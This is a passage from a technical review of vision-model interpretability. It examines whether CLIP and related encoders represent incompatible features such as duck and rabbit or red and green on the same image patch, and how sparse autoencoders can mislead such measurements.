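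To connect this with binding, they gave each pair of properties a score for how much the two share neurons. For red and square, it is

S = Σ (a_red + a_square)

where a_red and a_square are a neuron's affinities and the sum runs over the 1,000 most selective neurons. Pairs with higher scores tended to lie closer together in CLIP's output, and a simple classifier confused them more often.

The score S doesn't measure sharing, because it adds each neuron's affinities for the two properties. If one neuron responds only to red and another only to square, their affinities are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and S is 2. S is also 2 if both neurons respond equally to red and square, with affinities of (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying each neuron's two affinities before summing across neurons would distinguish these cases, giving 0 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. As defined, S is high whenever both properties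 are common among the selected neurons' top pictures.

The error measure has a similar problem. It counts how often a picture's vector lies closer to the average for the wrong property. A high count can show that two averages are close together, but not that CLIP gave the square's colour to the circle. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues call the correlation weak and say that a causal link remains to be shown. Their finding that some neurons respond to several properties is believable and unsurprising, but their correlations don't really support the claim that such neurons cause binding errors.

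One of their examples uses a picture of a red square and a green circle. They gave CLIP the text "a green square", which the picture doesn't contain, and mapped the regions that contributed most to the match. The map highlighted both objects. They interpret this as a failure of binding, but each object matches half of the description, so a model that correctly represented which colour belonged to which shape could still respond to both as partial matches. A better test would compare the scores for "a green square" and "a red square". If the two were about equal, CLIP would have lost the link between colour and shape.

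Shared neurons could still make binding harder by making the features themselves less distinct. Savietto and colleagues report that models make more search errors when the directions for the relevant properties are more similar. But similar directions often belong to similar colours, and a model may confuse red with orange even on a single object. That is an error about which colour is present, whereas a binding error can occur even when the model distinguishes the two colours perfectly.

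### When two active colours are a mistake

When an image shows a red square beside a green circle, features for red and green can both be active, and this becomes an error only if the colours lose their connection to their objects or locations. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) distinguishes this error from inventing an object. It classifies a hallucination as "attribute-binding" only when the model identifies the objects correctly but gives a property to the wrong one.

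Suppose the square and the circle each cover one patch. Three very different representations would give the same average activity over the picture:

| Representation | Red and green on the square | Red and green on the circle | Average red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 and 0 | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Colours swapped | 0 and 2 | 2 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Link lost | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

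Only the bottom row has both colour features active on the same patch. Some joint activation is bound to occur in a real encoder because patch tokens exchange information, and weak activation of green on the square is harmless if red is clearly stronger. None of these studies reports how active the green feature is on the red square's own patches. That measurement would show how active a colour feature normally is on an object that doesn't have that colour. This baseline is needed to judge joint activation of two colours on a blue banana or two animals on a duck-rabbit.

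Linking red and green to separate objects also removes the conflict between them, since they are incompatible only if they belong to the same thing. The duck-rabbit conflict can't be removed this way, because LLaVA counts the drawing as one object. If the model bound both the duck and the rabbit features to that object, the binding would be correct but the result would be a contradiction.

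## Features that exclude each other: left and right, red and green

If a network's features for duck and rabbit couldn't both be strong in the same place, it would never represent one animal as both. One feature might suppress the other through the network's weights, or the two might lie along opposite directions and cancel when added. Researchers have found this kind of suppression in an older vision network. The case for opposite directions comes mostly from theory and very small models, and measurements on real vision models only partly support it.

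### Dogs facing left and dogs facing right

InceptionV1 is an older type of image classifier called a convolutional network. Each of its units computes a weighted sum over a small window of the previous layer, using the same weights at every position in the image. A function called ReLU then replaces negative results with zero. An active unit excites a unit in the next layer if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

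In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined single units in this network and the weights that connect them. The network had learned to distinguish about a hundred breeds of dog, and many of its units respond to parts of dogs. Units for dog heads facing left and units for dog heads facing right form two mirrored pathways over three layers, and the pathways inhibit each other at each step. Later units combine the pathways and respond to a head facing either way.

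To illustrate such inhibition with invented numbers, suppose that in each layer, each pathway's new activity is its old activity minus half of the other's, with negative results set to zero. A final unit adds the two pathways together.

| Picture | Left and right at the start | After one layer | After two layers | Final unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head clearly facing left | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
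| Ambiguous, favouring left | 1 and 0.8 | 0.6 and 0.3 | 0.45 and 0 | 0.45 |
| Evenly ambiguous | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the evidence slightly favours left, two layers are enough to suppress the right-facing pathway. When the evidence is exactly balanced, the tie persists because the signal passes through each layer only once, so a small random advantage can't build up. Mutual inhibition can therefore either select one reading or leave both weakly active.

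The final unit responds most to the clearly left-facing head, which activated only one pathway from the start. Olah and colleagues describe the circuit as having some properties of XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

Because each unit covers only a small window, the inhibition should act mainly between units that cover the same part of the picture. Two dogs facing each other from opposite edges could still activate both pathways. A network ought to treat incompatible properties this way, since facing left excludes facing right only for a single head. Some units in the circuit are also sensitive to where the parts are. For example, units that detect a head with a neck respond to the head only when it is on the correct side.

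Ambiguous drawings would be an interesting test of the circuit. In the duck-rabbit, the duck and the rabbit face opposite ways, so a similar circuit for animal heads in general would receive evidence for both directions. But Olah and colleagues don't report showing the network an ambiguous head. They inferred the inhibition from the weights, and only planned to test their account by editing them. A negative weight means that one unit inhibits another, but not necessarily enough to silence it on a real picture. Olah and colleagues also mention that parts of a head can influence the later units more directly, without passing through the left and right pathways.

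The same network's curve detectors, which each respond to curved lines at a particular orientation, are a simpler example. Detectors in earlier layers excite a curve detector if they respond to similar orientations and inhibit it if they respond to opposing ones. As a curve rotates, one detector gradually stops responding while the next one starts. Detectors for neighbouring orientations can therefore be active together, although a single curve has only one orientation.

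### Inhibition in vision transformers

CLIP's vision encoder is a transformer, which could produce the same effect in several ways. Its feed-forward blocks have negative weights too. Attention weights are never negative, but an attention head can reduce a feature's activity by adding to a patch token a vector that points against the feature's direction. Neither Agate nor Takatsuki and colleagues traced the connections between duck and rabbit features, so their experiments don't show whether CLIP contains anything like the dog-head circuit.

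A related pattern appears in DINOv2, the vision transformer trained without captions. Fel, Wang and colleagues (*Into the Rabbit Hull*, 2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on its activations, allowing eight active features per token. For several classes of photograph, including rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three features that mattered most for classification was what they call an "Elsewhere" feature. It is active on much of the picture but not on the animal, and it turns off when the animal is removed. For rabbits, it seems to mean roughly "there is a rabbit, but not here".

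The rabbit feature and the "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits exclude each other on any one patch, but both are active in the same picture. This doesn't show that a rabbit feature inhibits a duck feature. The rabbit and "Elsewhere" features don't represent competing interpretations of the picture, since both depend on a rabbit being present. Fel and colleagues also don't trace how the "Elsewhere" feature is suppressed on the animal.

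"Elsewhere" features also complicate the search for joint activation. Agate selected the features that best separate photographs of rabbits from photographs of ducks, and an "Elsewhere" feature could pass that test. If CLIP has such features, some of the activity that Agate counted for the rabbit may come from the blank paper around the drawing. A map of where the selected features are active would show whether it does, but only if the map covered the background as well as the animal.

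### Two features on one axis

Two features can also exclude each other without inhibitory weights if they share a single axis. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed why a network might learn this. They trained very small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it.

In one experiment, the network had to store five features, some more important than others, in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it gave each of the two most important features its own dimension and dropped the other three. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposite pairs, with one pair on each axis. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

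Opposite pairs are useful because they let a network store two features on one axis. If each feature is either 0 or 1, the axis can hold their difference. Duck alone then gives +1, rabbit alone gives −1, and neither gives 0. One ReLU unit recovers the duck's strength from the positive side, and another recovers the rabbit's from the negative side. The outputs are correct unless both features are active, in which case the difference is 0 and the network treats both as absent.

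The error from sharing therefore depends on how often both features are active together, and it is zero if they never are. If each is independently active on 20% of inputs, both are active on 4%. The squared error on those inputs is 2, so the average error is 0.08. Dropping one feature and always guessing its average value would give an error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, twice as much. If each were independently active on half of the inputs, sharing would give an error of 0.5 and dropping one would give 0.25.

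Features for incompatible properties look like good candidates for opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues tested features that tend not to occur together. The networks tended to place them so that each lowers the reading of the other, ideally in exactly opposite directions. The ReLU easily removes a negative reading by setting it to zero. If the directions were at an acute angle instead, a rabbit would produce a small false duck reading, and the network would need a threshold to remove it.

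Features that rarely appear together can share units without being opposites, though. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a unit that detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly respond to dogs. They suggest that the network can still recover the dog feature later as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

### How much two active features reduce each other

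The effect of the angle is simple to calculate. Let the duck and rabbit directions both have length one, with an angle t between them, and let both features be active at strength 1 on the same patch. The patch token then contains the sum of the two directions. Projecting this sum onto the duck direction gives 1 for the duck itself plus cos t for the rabbit's contribution, and the rabbit reading is the same:

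reading = 1 + cos t

| Angle | Duck alone: duck reading | Duck alone: rabbit reading | Both active: each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 120° | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 180° | 1 | −1 | 0 |

When the directions of the two features are at right angles, neither feature affects the reading of the other. At 120°, each reading falls by half, but a patch with both features is still easy to distinguish from one with neither. When the directions are opposite, the features cancel completely, and later layers can't recover them from that token unless other directions also carry some information about the duck or the rabbit.

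If the strengths are unequal, the stronger feature stays active but reads weaker. With opposite directions, a duck at 0.9 and a rabbit at 0.5 give a duck reading of 0.4 and a rabbit reading of −0.4, which a ReLU turns into 0. A researcher would see the same readings on that patch as for a plain duck at strength 0.4, even though the picture supported both animals.

The theory therefore predicts that no single patch can show both the duck and the rabbit if their features lie in opposite directions. This is compatible with Agate's result that both pools passed their thresholds on all twelve duck-rabbits, because one patch could show the duck and another the rabbit. Averaging the SAE's activities over the picture keeps both features visible, because those activities are never negative, whereas averaging the patch tokens before applying the SAE would let duck patches and rabbit patches cancel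 out.

### Most rivals can't be opposite each other

A vision model can recognise many animals besides ducks and rabbits, but a direction has only one exact opposite. If n directions of length one have an average cosine of c between pairs, the squared length of their sum is n + n(n − 1)c. A squared length can't be negative, so c can't be lower than −1/(n − 1).

| Number of rival features | Lowest possible average cosine | Reading when two with that cosine are active |
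|---|---|---|
| 2 | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −0.11 | 0.89 |
| 100 | −0.01 | 0.99 |

If the feature directions for ten colours were spread out as evenly as possible, each colour would reduce the others' readings by only 11%. With a hundred animals, the reduction would be 1%, too little to notice. Strong cancellation between a given pair of features is therefore less likely when they belong to a large set of mutually exclusive features, even if no two ever occur together in training.

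Some pairs could still be exactly opposite. A hundred animals could share fifty axes, two on each, with the same average of about −0.01. But if the pairing were random, the rabbit would have only a 1 in 99 chance of being the duck's opposite. The pentagon in the five-feature experiment lies between these extremes. Features at neighbouring corners are 72° apart and would each read 1.31 when both are active, while features at non-neighbouring corners are 144° apart and would each read 0.19.

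These calculations show what is possible, but they don't establish what a large model learns. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far their results apply to real networks. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that these geometric limits don't predict which arrangement a network learns, and that the arrangement depends on the training objective and the data.

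### Red, green and blue in CLIP

Stein, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositionality in Concept Learning*, measured the angles between CLIP's vectors for incompatible colours. They used computer-generated pictures of single objects in three colours and three shapes. They averaged CLIP's vectors for all the pictures of red objects to get a vector for red, and did the same for the other colours and the shapes. They also centred the vectors by subtracting the overall average from each one.

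The colour vectors were roughly at right angles to the shape vectors, but not to one another. Stein and colleagues found the same pattern for the colours and sizes of birds in photographs. They link the pattern to which properties can be combined, since an object can be red and a sphere but not red and blue.

Centring by itself produces much of this pattern, which looks like support for the idea that rival features oppose each other. After the overall average is subtracted, the three colour vectors must add up to zero if each colour has the same number of pictures. Three vectors that add up to zero can't all be at right angles, and if they have equal lengths, each pair must have a cosine of −0.5. With only two colours, the cosine would always be −1.

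A made-up example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose the average vector is (10, 1, 0) for red objects and (10, 0, 1) for blue objects, where the 10 represents something all the pictures share.

| Subtracted from both vectors | Red | Blue | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (10, 1, 0) | (10, 0, 1) | 0.99 |
| Average of red and blue | (0, 0.5, −0.5) | (0, −0.5, 0.5) | −1 |
| Average of grey objects, (10, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

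The two colours look almost identical, exactly opposite or unrelated, depending on the baseline. The grey baseline is the most useful for studying joint activation because it measures what each colour adds to an object that has neither.

The paper's theorem assumes that every combination, such as red sphere or blue cube, has an independent random vector. Even then, the centred averages for colours are roughly at right angles to those for shapes, while some averages within each group are not at right angles to each other. The pattern therefore depends little on CLIP, and would appear even in a model whose vectors for a red sphere and a red cube had nothing in common.

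Stein and colleagues' measurements may work well for their purpose, which was to find features that can be combined, but the measurements can't show whether red and green features in CLIP would cancel each other on one patch. Each vector also represents a whole picture of a single object, and no picture in the test contained two incompatible colours.

### January and February

Whether two properties are logically incompatible may matter less for the geometry than how often they occur together in the training data. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, studied this with small networks similar to those of Elhage and colleagues. Such a network reconstructs feature i as

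f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ)

where w is a feature's direction, f its strength, b an offset, and the sum runs over all the other features j. With two directions of length one, both features at strength 1 and no offset, the expression inside the brackets is 1 + cos t.

The sum is usually treated as noise. Prieto and colleagues show that it can also help, because a network can place features that often occur together at sharp angles, so that each raises the reading of the other. In one experiment they used twelve features whose correlations form a circle, with each feature most related to its neighbours. The arrangement depended on how many dimensions the network had:

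- With fewer than six, the directions formed a circle, so neighbours supported each other.
- With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs.
- With twelve, they were at right angles, since there was room for all of them.

The researchers then trained networks on data showing which of 10,000 common words occur together in Wikipedia passages. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto two dimensions. January occurs with February and December more often than with August, and the learned directions reflected this. "December" also helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

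A date can't be in both January and February, yet the network placed the two months near each other because texts that mention one often mention the other. Red and green may be a similar case. An object can't be both colours all over, but pictures often contain both, and their captions may mention both. If CLIP's features follow such statistics, the features for red and green could be at an acute or right angle, and both would be easy to read even from the same patch. Ducks and rabbits probably appear together less often, but they share settings such as farms and grass.

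Prieto and colleagues trained their networks on synthetic data and word lists, not pictures. Their results show that incompatibility alone doesn't lead to opposite directions, but they don't establish the angles between features in a vision model. Predicting those angles also requires knowing whether to count co-occurrence by patch, picture or caption, because red and green can often appear in the same picture but rarely on the same patch.

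### Black and white in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues took pairs of features from their SAE for the vision model DINOv2 and compared how often both were active on the same token with how similar their directions were. The correlation was 0.28, so co-occurrence accounts for only about 8% of the variation in similarity. They add that some positive correlation may follow automatically from the way SAEs reconstruct activations.

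The low figure doesn't show how incompatible features, such as duck and rabbit, are arranged. An SAE with 32,000 features has about 512 million pairs, and only a tiny fraction of them are incompatible. A strong pattern among those few pairs could easily have no visible effect on the overall figure.

A few pairs of features lay in almost exactly opposite directions, including left and right, white and black, and vertical and horizontal lines. These pairs are the clearest evidence of opposite features in a large vision model, and they concern properties that one thing can't have at the same time.

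But most of these pairs are better described as two ends of one scale than as two separate features, as Fel and colleagues also suggest. Position runs from left to right, and brightness from black to white. The SAE can't give a feature a negative activity, so it needs two features in opposite directions to cover both ends. Line orientation also fits, though it is less obviously a scale. A line looks the same after half a turn, so the natural way to put orientations on a circle is to double the angle. The 90° between vertical and horizontal then becomes 180°, so they point in opposite directions.

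The opposite pairs in DINOv2 make it plausible that features for left-facing and right-facing heads exclude each other by geometry in some models, but they are much weaker evidence about species or about colours such as red and green. Duck and rabbit, for example, aren't the two ends of any obvious scale, and no familiar animal lies halfway between them as grey lies between black and white.

Opposite pairs can also cause problems for the SAE itself. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) examines a toy network in which one SAE feature matched both members of an opposite pair but was active for only one.

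### Half a duck and half a rabbit

Directions may not be the best description of a vision model's features. Fel and colleagues propose that a token is a sum of several mixtures, each combining a few prototypes. For example, a patch on a rabbit might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures.

Within each mixture, the weights are never negative and add up to one, so raising one means lowering at least one other. If the animal mixture has a weight of 0.9 on duck and 0.1 on rabbit, raising rabbit to 0.5 means lowering duck to 0.5 or less. Both can be active on the same patch, but not both at full strength. Mixing them evenly doesn't cancel them out, the way it would if their directions were opposite. If the duck and rabbit prototypes have length one and are at right angles, an even mixture gives a reading of 0.5 for each.

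Two full-strength features at 120° would also give a reading of 0.5 for both, as would two half-strength features at right angles. One picture can't distinguish these explanations, but a series of drawings that gradually turn from duck to rabbit might. In a mixture of just these two animals, the readings should always add up to the same total, while independent features could both be strong on one drawing and both weak on another. The test would need to control for how much each drawing resembles any animal.

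The argument for mixtures starts from attention, where each head outputs a weighted average of vectors and the model adds the outputs of several heads. It doesn't account for the transformer layer's feed-forward block or the token's previous value, which the layer carries over.

In a test on real activations, Fel and colleagues rebuilt the tokens of photographs from mixtures of prototypes. With as few as ten prototypes per picture, the error was lower than the SAE's. That comparison favours the mixtures if the prototypes are chosen anew for each picture, because the SAE must use the same features for every picture. They call their evidence preliminary and say other kinds of geometry could produce the same results. They also prove that one layer's activations generally don't determine a unique set of underlying mixtures, so a weight of 0.5 on "duck" might depend on how the researcher divides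 up the prototypes.

### The angle between duck and rabbit

None of these geometry studies reports the angle between a duck feature and a rabbit feature, but one could calculate it from Agate's SAE and feature pools. The simplest measure is the cosine between the average direction of the fifteen duck features and the average direction of the fifteen rabbit features. The SAE's directions are a better starting point than the average activations for duck and rabbit photographs, because centring those two averages on their shared mean would force a cosine of −1.

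The angles between individual features should be reported too, since averaging can exaggerate a slight opposition. If the fifteen directions in each pool are at right angles to one another, each average has a length of only about 0.26. A cosine of just −0.05 between every duck feature and every rabbit feature would then give the two averages a cosine of −0.75, so the pools would look strongly opposed even though single features hardly affect each other. Comparing ducks with dogs, horses and other animals in the same way would show whether ducks and rabbits are unusually opposed.

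An angle near 90° would geometrically allow both features to be active at full strength on one patch. But negative weights can make one feature suppress another at any angle, so researchers would still have to measure both features' activity on the shared patches of an ambiguous drawing.

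## How far sparse autoencoders can be trusted on joint activation

Researchers usually measure features on a shared patch with an SAE, which is trained to reconstruct each token as a sum of learned directions. Two SAE features may be active together because the model represents both properties, or because the SAE has no better way to reconstruct the token. Training also rewards an SAE for using few features, so it may leave out a property that the token contains.

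### Two features on one word

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied joint activation in two language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b, which process text as tokens (words or parts of words). If two features are independent, the share of tokens on which both are active is the product of their separate shares, so features active on 1% and 2% of tokens would both be active on 0.02%. They found that most features are independent, but a small fraction form clusters whose members are active together more often than chance would predict. To find the clusters, they scored each pair of features by dividing the number of tokens on which both were active by the number on which at least one was. They then removed the links between the lowest-scoring pairs until no cluster had more than 200 features.

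One cluster in Gemma responds to the word "of" in phrases about quantity. It has a feature for "some of" and another for "all of", and both are active on "most of". When the "some of" feature is stronger, the phrase tends to be something like "many of", and when the "all of" feature is stronger, it tends to be "almost all of". Clarke and colleagues call this composition because the two features together describe a meaning that neither has alone.

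A cluster of features in GPT-2 Small responds to the word "how". One feature is active in questions such as "How did you guys meet?", and another is active when "how" expresses a degree, as in "how difficult this issue is". In a fragment like "how I train you", which could be a question or a statement, several features are active at once. Clarke and colleagues suggest that this mixture reflects uncertainty about the meaning.

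The researchers distinguished composition from uncertainty by plotting the two features' activities against each other and reading the texts that fell between the extremes. They had no formal test, and the activities look much the same in both cases, with one feature's activity falling as the other's rises. Readers tell the cases apart by knowing that "many of" has one meaning and "how I train you" has two.

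The same doubt applies to the duck-rabbit. Its head is shaped partway between a typical duck's and a typical rabbit's. An SAE without a feature for that shape might reconstruct it by combining a duck feature and a rabbit feature, much as Gemma's SAE reconstructs "many of". Both features would then be active on one patch even if CLIP represented a single odd-looking head rather than two candidate animals.

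### Why wider SAEs show less of it

Clarke and colleagues compared SAEs with between 768 and 49,152 features, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small. The clusters became smaller and rarer as the number of features grew. GPT-2 was the same throughout, so the change came from the SAEs. The researchers suggest that a small SAE only has room for general features such as "red" and "circle", and must combine them, while a large one can learn "red circle" as a single feature.

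They are less sure how a larger SAE would affect clusters caused by uncertainty. It might separate more meanings, which would make the clusters larger. Or it might learn one feature for the clear uses of a word and another for the ambiguous ones. The joint activation would then disappear even though the model was as uncertain as before.

Some of the decline in raw co-occurrence is simple counting. If k of an SAE's p features are active on every token, the average pair is active together on a share of tokens equal to the number of active pairs divided by the number of possible pairs:

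k(k − 1) / (p(p − 1))

Costa and Tolooshams (2026) found in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that trained SAEs follow this formula closely when features that never activate are excluded. Clarke and colleagues' comparison with independent features largely corrects for the effect, unlike a plain count of shared patches.

Agate's SAE has p = 65,536 features, of which k = 32 are active on each patch, so the average pair of features is active together on about one patch in 4.3 million. Fifteen duck features and fifteen rabbit features make 225 pairs. If the active features were drawn at random, a picture with 576 patches would have an average of 0.03 cases of a duck feature and a rabbit feature on the same patch. With 500 active features per patch instead of 32, the average for the same model and picture would be 7.5. Real features aren't random, since two animal features are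 both more likely to be active on any animal's head, so 0.03 is too low to serve as a baseline. But the comparison shows that a count of shared patches means little by itself, because it depends so heavily on k.

### How sparsity hides the weaker reading

The pressure towards few active features works against joint activation directly. Suppose a token contains the duck direction at strength a and the rabbit direction at strength b, and the two are at right angles. An SAE with a penalty λ on total activity does best when its two activities, z_duck and z_rabbit, minimise

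(a − z_duck)² + (b − z_rabbit)² + λ(z_duck + z_rabbit)

The solution is to subtract λ/2 from each strength and set any negative result to zero. With a duck strength of a = 1, a rabbit strength of b = 0.3 and λ = 0.8, the duck feature has an activity of 0.6 and the rabbit feature has none. The SAE's output therefore shows only the duck, even though the rabbit was almost a third as strong in the token.

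The penalty also favours combined features. If both animals have strength 1, separate features have a total activity of 2. A single direction halfway between them could reconstruct the same token with an activity of √2, or about 1.41, which is 29% less. In an SAE with a fixed number of active features, using the combined direction would also leave room for another feature. Duck-rabbits are too rare in training images for an SAE to learn a feature specific to them, but it could well learn one for "small animal's head in profile". Agate's selection would reject such a feature because it doesn't separate ducks from rabbits, so both pools would lack the part of the drawing it accounted for.

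How much gets lost depends on the SAE's settings. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Prisma*, published SAEs for every layer of a small CLIP model with 32-pixel patches. As in their steering study, they report many more active features per image patch, about 500 or more, than per token in GPT-2 Small. Three neighbouring layers from one of their sets show the effect of the penalty:

| Layer | Penalty | Active features per patch | Variance explained |
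|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.00000009 | 855 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 89 | 72% |
| 11 | 0.0000003 | 829 | 99% |

The SAEs used 855 features per patch in layer 9 of CLIP, 89 in layer 10 and 829 in layer 11. The number of properties CLIP represents probably doesn't change that much between adjacent layers. The drop in layer 10 more likely comes from the SAE's sparsity penalty, which was hundreds of times larger there. That SAE also reconstructed less of the layer's activations.

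Joseph and colleagues suggest that images might need more features than text because images may carry denser information and because researchers developed the training methods for language. A patch also covers more content than a word, since this CLIP model divides a picture into about 50 patches, whereas GPT-2 can read 1,024 tokens. The patches in LLaVA's encoder have less than a fifth of the area, so each may need fewer features. Agate's SAE explained 93% of the variance with only 32 features, which suggests that the limit is less damaging there than the figure of 500 implies.

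### How overlapping directions create a false pair

An SAE's features also affect one another through the angles between their directions. If d₁ and d₂ are directions of length one with activities z₁ and z₂, the squared length of their sum is

z₁² + z₂² + 2(d₁·d₂)z₁z₂

The last term is nonzero only when both features are active and their directions overlap. Costa and Tolooshams call its average over the data effective interference. It can be positive or negative, and it depends on the angle between the directions and on how often and how strongly the features are active together. In SAEs whose encoder and decoder directions can differ, which is the usual design, the absolute values of these averages added up to roughly 40–50% of the reconstruction's average squared length. With their signs included, they added up to about 15–25%.

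Costa and Tolooshams obtained these figures mainly from Pythia-160M, a small language model, so the size of the effect in CLIP is unknown. Still, the figures make it risky to treat each active feature as a part of the token that is independent of the others.

Overlapping SAE directions could produce a false pair. Suppose an SAE's duck and rabbit directions are 60° apart. Adding both at strength 1 gives a vector of length √3 halfway between them. If CLIP had its own direction for "small animal's head" at that halfway point, and the SAE had failed to learn it, the SAE could reconstruct the token perfectly as equal parts duck and rabbit. The reconstruction error would not reveal the mistake, but other pictures might, because the same two features would also be active together on squirrels and mice.

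### Holes and neighbours

An SAE for images processes each patch token separately, so shuffling a picture's 576 tokens would not change the value of the training objective. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, show that this amounts to assuming that neighbouring patches are independent. In real images they are clearly related, and in DINOv2 a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than other patches from the same picture do.

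The result is fragmentation, where the feature for an object may be missing from some of the patches inside it and other features activate there instead. For example, the duck feature might be active on one patch of a duck-rabbit's beak and the rabbit feature on the next, even though the two tokens were nearly identical and each contained some of both. Counting patch by patch would then find no joint activation. Agate's pools of fifteen features reduce this problem when the features that "rabbit" is split into are all in the rabbit pool, but they don't help when the fixed limit on active features excludes the weaker animal.

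Mencattini and colleagues changed SAE training to encourage neighbouring patches to share features. For a fixed-limit SAE on DINOv2, this raised the score for matching labelled regions of photographs from 57.5 to 65.4, and a measure of how consistent features are within a region from 15.5 to 25.9. Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine detail.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) that estimates part of each patch's features from the surrounding patches alone could create joint activation in the duck-rabbit image. If a patch with only rabbit evidence were surrounded by duck patches, the SAE could assign it a duck feature too. This makes the method better suited to finding clean features than to testing whether two of them are active in the same patch.

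### Active in one place, caused in another

Even an accurate map of active features can mislead, because the cause of a feature's activity may be elsewhere in the picture. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a feature they named "Despair". In one picture it is most active on a patch of background floor, but a heap of spilled pills causes the activity. They found this by tracing the feature's activity backwards through CLIP to the patches that contributed most.

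To check the tracing, they started from a blank image and restored patches of the original, beginning with those the tracing ranked highest. The feature's activity returned faster than when they began with the patches where the feature was most active. This is good evidence that the most active patches are often not the most important.

Han and colleagues also examined the first 100 SAE features in each layer by hand. In early layers, hardly any were active away from their cause. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. Agate studied the same layer in a CLIP model of the same design. If that rate applied to Agate's 30 duck and rabbit features, about four of them would be active away from their cause, and there would be around a 1% chance that none were. The rate is uncertain because it rests on the researchers' own judgement of 100 features, and Agate selected features in a way that may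 favour or exclude such cases.

A rabbit feature active on the beak in the duck-rabbit drawing could therefore depend entirely on the rabbit's mouth, on the other side of the head. If a duck feature on the same patch depended on the beak, both features would be active on that patch, but they would not be interpretations of the same lines. Tracing each feature back to the parts of the image that activate it would settle this, and the strongest result would be that the same lines activate both.

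### Other training runs, other features

SAEs start from random numbers, and two training runs on the same activations don't learn the same features. Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained five SAEs with 4,096 features each on SigLIP2, an encoder similar to CLIP. They paired the features of two runs to make the paired directions as similar as possible, and the average cosine similarity was only 0.16. For the 512 features with the highest average activity in each run, which account for about 99% of all activity, it was 0.92.

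So the common features are quite stable, but most of the rare ones aren't. Duck and rabbit features may well be among the rare ones, since few photographs show either animal. Agate required a feature to be active on its own controls, which excludes dead features but not features that are rare in images. But Papadimitriou and colleagues used one vector per picture rather than patch tokens, so their figures don't transfer directly.

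Two features with a high cosine similarity can still behave differently. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) removed a feature from every token of a layer and recorded the change in the encoder's output, then did the same with its partner from another run. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the original change. Depending on the encoder, layer and SAE size, 12% to 70% of pairs passed. None passed when Li shuffled the partners or used an SAE with random directions, so a lenient criterion doesn't explain the passes.

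Li also compares what the two features add to the tokens themselves. If c is the cosine between their directions, ρ the cosine between their activities across all patches, and r the ratio of their overall strengths, the relative error is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

If the directions and strengths match perfectly (c = r = 1) but the activities across patches have a cosine of 0.8, the error is 0.4, above Li's limit of 0.25. This matters for joint activation, which depends on the pattern across patches. Two runs could learn the same duck and rabbit directions and still differ in which patches both are active.

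Good reconstruction does not protect against any of this. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested 27 combinations of SAE type, vision encoder and image collection. To measure whether features make sense, they had a language model guess each feature's meaning from captions of patches and the feature's activity on them. The language model then predicted the feature's activity on other pictures, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real values. The SAEs explained between 89% and 99% of the variance, but their average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, and the SAE with the lowest score explained 95%.

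Most of the usual measures of SAE quality correlated only weakly or moderately with one another, and none correlated strongly with this score. The 93% that Agate's SAE explains is therefore weak evidence of whether its duck features mean "duck". Captions leave out a lot of detail, so a low score may sometimes reflect a poor caption instead of a poor feature. Shuffling the captions reduced the score to about zero, which suggests that the score does measure something real. In a small survey on two features, the score also agreed moderately with people's performance on the same task (a correlation of 0.62 over 14 pictures, 95% interval 0.13 to 0.87).

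### Designing a sound test

A convincing test needs pictures where we already know which features should be active, such as Takatsuki and colleagues' control pictures of a duck, a rabbit, or both. The table shows how duck and rabbit features should respond to each control picture if the measurement works, and what two accounts of the duck-rabbit predict.

| Picture | Both active in the picture | Both active on the same patch |
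|---|---|---|
| Plain duck or plain rabbit | rarely | rarely |
| Duck beside a rabbit | yes | rarely, mostly where they touch |
| Duck-rabbit, readings on different parts | yes | rarely |
| Duck-rabbit, readings on the same lines | yes | often |

The plain drawings should also be used to set the thresholds. Researchers could use half of the plain rabbit drawings to find the level of duck activity that only 5% of them exceed on any patch, then check that rate on the other half. They could set the rabbit threshold the same way with plain ducks. These thresholds would be much stricter than Agate's, which up to half of one-sided pictures could pass. If twelve ambiguous drawings were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false result, three or more false results would occur only 2% of the time.

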